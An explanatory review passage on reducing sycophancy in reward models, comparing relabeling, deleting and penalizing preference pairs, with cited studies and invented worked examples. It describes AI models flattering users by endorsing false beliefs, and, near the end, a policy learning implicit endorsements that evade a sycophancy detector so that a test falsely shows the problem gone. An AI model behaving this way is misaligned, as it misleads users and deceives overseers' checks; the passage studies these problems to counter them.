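A developer who relabels a conversation instead of deleting it can get the new judgment from an expert or from a language model that follows written principles, or can reverse the old one. The 572 corrected labels in *WildReward* had a large effect on a reward model, so a few hundred badly chosen corrections could presumably do a lot of harm.

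### Choosing which pairs to relabel

If 100 people compare the warm endorsement with the warm correction in the case of the silent friend, and 73 choose the endorsement, it leads by 46 votes. Deleting one of its votes cuts the lead by one, while reversing that vote cuts it by two, so a developer could produce a tie by deleting 46 votes or reversing 23. For the same reason, wrongly reversing a good label does twice as much harm as wrongly deleting it. By this count, reversing a set of doubtful labels is better than deleting them only if more than half of them are wrong.

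Shapira and colleagues' theory narrows the search to pairs in which one response endorses a false belief and the other corrects it. To find these pairs, a grader has to decide whether the user's belief is unfounded and which response endorses it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that graders differ a good deal on this, so two graders could give a developer quite different lists of pairs to relabel.

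Interpretable features make the selection easier to check. Each feature in Movva and colleagues' audit has a description in words, so a developer could rank pairs by a feature such as acceptance of the user's account of a conflict, then read the top examples before changing any label. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 of the audit's features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. But a short list of features can miss endorsement. The audit found 24 distinct differences between responses in Community Alignment with 32 features, and 72 with 128 features. The features also leave out the prompts, so someone has to check those separately.

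In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and used a sparse autoencoder to split the models' internal activations into 16,384 features. They took the features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each one was to safety, and kept 32. They used these features to score every pair by how much safer the chosen response was than the rejected one.

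Deleting the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on safety items from 94.9% to 96.5%. Deleting a random 4% lowered it to 94.3%. Deleting more of the lowest-scoring pairs helped less, perhaps because it also removed rare borderline cases that help the model generalize.

A developer who adapted this method to sycophancy would also have to decide which features count as good. The method treats features more common in chosen responses as the safe ones, which works if most labels are right. But in ratings by upset users, endorsement may be more common in the chosen responses.

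Researchers can also use a majority vote of reward models to find labels that look wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method flagged a pair if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response above the chosen one. Deleting the flagged pairs gave the best average results on all four datasets.

For emotional conversations, however, a committee could make the labels worse. If its members share a bias toward endorsement, they will flag the pairs in which an upset user chose a correction, and the developer will delete or reverse some of the most valuable labels in the data. Yeh and Li could not measure how many bad labels each method found or how many good ones it flagged, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong.

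### Detecting unfamiliar conversations

A developer who can collect only a few new labels might want them where the reward model is least certain. If the developer deliberately deleted a topic, the classifier that filtered it out can find it again. A more general detector is useful for unplanned gaps, such as a kind of family conflict that hardly any user has rated.

One such detector is disagreement among several reward models, known as an ensemble. But the models can all give the same score even when the data don't determine it. In the invented example where accuracy and warmth always occurred together in the task data, linear reward models that all started with both weights at zero would give the warm endorsement the same score.

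An uncertainty-aware reward model gives each response a range of scores, for example as a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. It can learn from the labels how much raters disagree about familiar topics. But if a topic is missing from the data, no labels train the score or the range, so the model may give a narrow range around a score that has no basis.

*Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, by Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, uses an energy-based score to find examples that the reward model may have misjudged. Such scores are calculated from a model's outputs and tend to be lower for inputs that resemble its training data. The team collects trusted labels for the flagged examples and updates both the reward model and the policy. This improved the policy's results on MT-Bench and the reward model's on RewardBench, two general benchmarks. The gains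 suggest that the new labels were useful, but they don't show what share of unfamiliar examples the score detected.

No published figures seem to exist for how often any of these methods recognizes an unfamiliar emotional conversation. Slightly unusual conversations are probably the hardest to recognize, since LeVine and colleagues found that small changes to responses reduced a reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence. A detector could also overlook a missing contrast in a familiar kind of conversation.

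Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms. If 2% of conversations are of an unfamiliar emotional kind, and the detector flags 80% of those and 10% of all others, only 14% of the flagged conversations will be of that kind. That is acceptable if a person reads each flagged conversation before changing its label, but it rules out reversing the labels automatically.

### Reversing labels

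Movva and colleagues ran the clearest test of reversed labels. In the Chatbot Arena data, the strongest examples of their refusal feature were pairs in which one response refused a toxic request and the other complied. Visitors almost always chose the one that complied. The team reversed the labels of up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained reward models from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

With the original labels, the reward model was right on 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety items, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels reversed, it was right on 46.2%. Its accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

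The experiment compares reversed labels with the original ones but not with deletion. Deleting the same pairs would have removed many of the labels against refusals, which might have brought accuracy closer to 25%, or above it if the base model already favored refusing. Reversing them also added labels in favor of refusals, so it probably had a larger effect than deletion would have. Confirming this would require training a third reward model without those pairs.

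The same labels affect how developers compare assistants. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 labels and recalculated Chatbot Arena's Elo scores, which use a rating system borrowed from chess. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. If votes that reward flattery are as common as the labels they reversed, correcting those votes could change which version of an assistant a developer releases.

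Yeh and Li's results are less favorable to reversal. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each dataset after deleting the doubtful pairs or reversing their labels. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers. The table shows the average scores when the committee of six reward models chose which pairs to delete or reverse. Scores are comparable only within a row.

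| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs deleted | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li tried both deletion and label reversal with five detection methods, and deletion scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. To find out why, they read 50 of the pairs that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a simple greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and the responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up. Reversing the label can't fix such a pair. Some of the other flagged labels were already correct, so reversing them made the data worse.

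The two studies are compatible because they selected pairs differently. Movva and colleagues selected pairs with one specific error, and nearly all of those labels were wrong by the standard they wanted to enforce. Yeh and Li's committee flagged pairs for any reason, so the set included correct labels and pairs with no good response. A developer should therefore reverse labels only for a narrow error that they understand well, and delete pairs that merely look doubtful. Yeh and Li measured general quality, using a reward model and GPT-4o as judges, so their results don't show whether reversing labels or deleting pairs would reduce sycophancy more.

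### Labels from clinicians

Experts can judge a conversation afresh instead of reversing what the user said. In October 2025, OpenAI described how this can work on a large scale for sensitive conversations. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad responses, and outside experts reviewed them. OpenAI then trained the model to follow the guides and measured its behavior before and after release.

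More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped. Some wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health, and others analyzed or rated the responses of different models. In one published example, far more serious than a quarrel between friends, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model warmly acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down.

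Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. OpenAI also used an automated grader to compare the update with the August version of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired responses from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | August GPT-5, responses meeting the standard | October GPT-5, responses meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
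| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores suggest a larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings do, although the two compare the update with different models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the automated tests were built around cases in which existing models did not yet respond well, so the earlier version was bound to score low on them. The update seems to have made performance only slightly worse on other tasks. On a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

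These results show that expert guidance can help a developer improve responses to vulnerable users, but they don't isolate the effect of relabeling. OpenAI does not report whether it used the clinicians' judgments to replace user ratings, to train a reward model, or as examples for the policy to imitate.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so a single expert's label is far from certain. If every response has a right answer, and clinicians make independent mistakes and are equally likely to mislabel desirable and undesirable responses, agreement of 74% implies that each is right about 85% of the time and that the majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. But if clinicians disagree because they have different ideas of good care, a larger panel will only measure more precisely how divided they are.

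Developers can keep that information by training on the share of experts who prefer each response. If three out of four prefer the warm correction to the warm endorsement, the best-fitting scores put the correction 1.1 points ahead. The reward model then learns a moderate preference instead of treating the majority's view as certain.

### Labels from principles and synthetic examples

Clinicians can't judge millions of conversations, so developers may have a language model apply written principles instead. The labels in PsyCoPref and in the relationship data that Anthropic made for Claude came from a procedure like this. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports such methods, because labels based on explicit rules can avoid the biases of human raters. But the rules have to cover the right problem, and none of PsyCoPref's seven principles concerns whether the client's beliefs are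 justified.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found some evidence that reward models trained on AI judgments are less sycophantic. They asked a language model to comment on poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and had GPT-4 judge which comments were more positive. A model that ignores the user's opinion should be about equally positive whether the user liked or disliked the poem. They then generated up to 32 comments per poem and had a reward model pick the best one.

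Using UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and AI judgments, to choose from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely. Doing the same with Starling-RM, which was trained only on AI judgments, had the opposite effect. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided direct human bias, or that it may have been too small to learn to favor sycophancy. However, a policy that others had trained with Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than a similar model without that training.

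Developers can also write the conversations themselves. Papadatos and Freedman summarize a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues, who fine-tuned four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on synthetic examples whose correct answers did not depend on what the user believed. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language technology, but the improvement did not extend to questions about politics or philosophy.

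The models in that experiment are old and learned by imitation rather than from a reward model. Still, the result suggests that developers should write synthetic examples about the conversations that matter, as Anthropic later did. Training a model on honest answers about language technology may do little to improve its replies to someone who is upset about a friend.

### When neither response is good

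Reversing a label can only change which of the two responses already in the pair is preferred. If a hurt user preferred a warm endorsement to a blunt correction, the reversed label rewards the blunt correction. If training on such pairs gave a reward of a − w, the best possible policy in the invented example, with β = 1, would be more honest but much colder. It would give the blunt correction 66.5% of the time, the warm correction 24.5% and the warm endorsement 9.0%.

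A better solution is to have an expert write a third response, a warm correction, which the developer could pair with each of the other two. It differs from the warm endorsement only in accuracy and from the blunt correction only in warmth, so the two pairs train the reward model to reward both accuracy and warmth. This takes more work than reversing a label, but it supplies the contrast that is missing when every available response is sycophantic or cold.

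Expert writing can introduce a new bias. If clinicians write every preferred response and a language model writes every rejected one, the reward model may learn to recognize the clinicians' style. In experiments with OLMo, Blank and colleagues showed how strongly a consistent difference between two writers can affect training. Clinicians could reduce this risk by making as few changes as possible to the assistant's response.

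Another option is to have experts relabel responses for honesty and leave tone to the users. The experts would judge only whether a response endorses an unfounded claim, and user ratings would decide between equally honest responses. Ratings from the user with the silent friend could then still train the reward model to favor replies that acknowledge that being left out hurts.

Movva and colleagues showed that developers can treat one preference separately from the rest. They fitted a personal weight for each annotator's preference for paragraphs over lists and kept the other weights the same for everyone. With 16 conversations per annotator, this predicted the annotators' other choices slightly better than one set of weights shared by everyone. Tone will be harder to separate from honesty than formatting is from content, because even a gentle correction can seem cold to someone who wanted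 agreement.

### Contested beliefs and implicit agreement

Some beliefs have no correct label. No expert can settle whether abortion is wrong, for example, though an expert can say that two days of silence do not prove a betrayal. If a developer replaced users' labels on the abortion question, the reward model would learn the moral views of whoever wrote the principles.

A developer can still label parts of the response. Experts can check its factual claims and whether it describes opposing views fairly. They can also compare how the assistant treats users on each side. If it challenges a user who opposes abortion but simply agrees with one who supports it, at least one of the two responses needs a different label. These labels don't cover which side is right, so the base model's leanings may still affect the reward model's scores. If these checks give no clear answer, deleting the pair is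 more defensible than inventing a correct response.

Graders will also miss some agreement because it is implicit. A reply might ask the hurt user how they plan to face their friend after such a betrayal, which accepts the accusation without stating it. Shapira and colleagues note that selective framing can make soft endorsement hard to tell from neutrality. OpenAI describes a similar problem in detecting users at risk of harming themselves or others, because the signs can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in an ordinary conversation. Graders therefore need the whole conversation, and their instructions should cover what a response assumes as well as what it states.

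The best evidence for relabeling comes from refusals. They are usually easy to recognize, and a developer's written policy is often enough to decide whether one was justified. Endorsement is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree, and whether it is justified may depend on facts the user left out. Results from refusals may therefore overstate how well relabeling would work for emotional support.

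Corrections can also go too far. The corrected labels in *WildReward* made the smaller reward model worse on harmless requests. The equivalent problem with sycophancy would be a reward model that favors contradicting users who are right, which is another reason to keep the labels from users who rejected the assistant's unjustified challenges. A developer should also test the reward model separately on valid and invalid claims.

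### Penalizing agreement instead

A developer can leave the labels alone and change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when a response endorses a false belief:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λA(x, y)

As before, A is 1 for a response that endorses the user's belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, which applies only to prompts that express a false belief. The smallest λ that stops training from making endorsement more common is

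λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here β is again the strength of the drift penalty, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) for endorsing and correcting responses. Of all the policies that endorse the belief no more often than the starting policy, this correction produces the one closest to the policy that the original reward would have produced.

In the invented example with the user ratings kept, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1.54 and β is 1, so λ is 1.57. The warm endorsement's reward falls from 2 to 0.43, and its share of responses falls from 70.5% to 33.3%, the same as before training. The warm correction's share rises from 25.9% to 58.7%.

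A larger penalty would make endorsement rarer than it was at the start. With λ = 4, the policy gives the warm endorsement 4.2% of the time, the warm correction 84.4% and the blunt correction 11.4%. Warm corrections are more common than with relabeling in the same example (69.0%) because the penalty preserves the users' strong preference for warmth. The exact comparison depends on the invented numbers, but preserving that preference is an advantage.

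Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work well on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a version with a single λ, which prevents endorsement from increasing on average. They derived both versions mathematically but did not test them.

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty in their experiments with poems. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic responses from a reward model's internal activations. They trained it on 80% of 398 examples, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. They then subtracted λ times the probe's score from UltraRM's reward. They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward.

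Choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more under UltraRM's original reward, but less with the penalty. Starling-RM already reduced this tendency without the penalty, and adding it strengthened the reduction. The team tested the penalty only by selecting among finished comments and did not train a policy on the new reward. They left for future work how much the penalty harms other qualities.

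The probe's training examples can easily make the penalty target the wrong behavior. Papadatos and Freedman realized that multiple-choice questions about opinions alone would teach the probe to penalize all agreement, so they added questions with known answers and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. But for the poems, their example of a good response to a user who liked the poem was neutral feedback, which could teach the probe to penalize enthusiasm. In emotional conversations, a probe trained this way might penalize a reply for acknowledging that someone is hurt.

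A policy can also learn to avoid the detector. The invented example could include a fourth reply, an implicit warm endorsement that earns the same reward of 2 but that the detector misses. If the policy starts by giving all four replies equally often and λ is 4, training makes the explicit endorsement rare but raises the implicit one from 25% to 69.6% of replies. Together, the two endorsements make up 70.9% of replies after training with the penalty, compared with 82.7% without it. In a test that used the same detector, sycophancy would appear to have almost disappeared.

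Relabeling is less exposed to this problem because people can check the corrected labels before training, and the policy never interacts with the detector that selected them. The policy can still exploit any mistakes the reward model learns. A penalty is easier to adjust, since changing λ does not require retraining the reward model. It can also be combined with filtering, because the detector's training examples do not have to come from users. The penalty would discourage endorsement in the deleted conversations, but it could not restore what the reward model learned about warmth from the deleted ratings.
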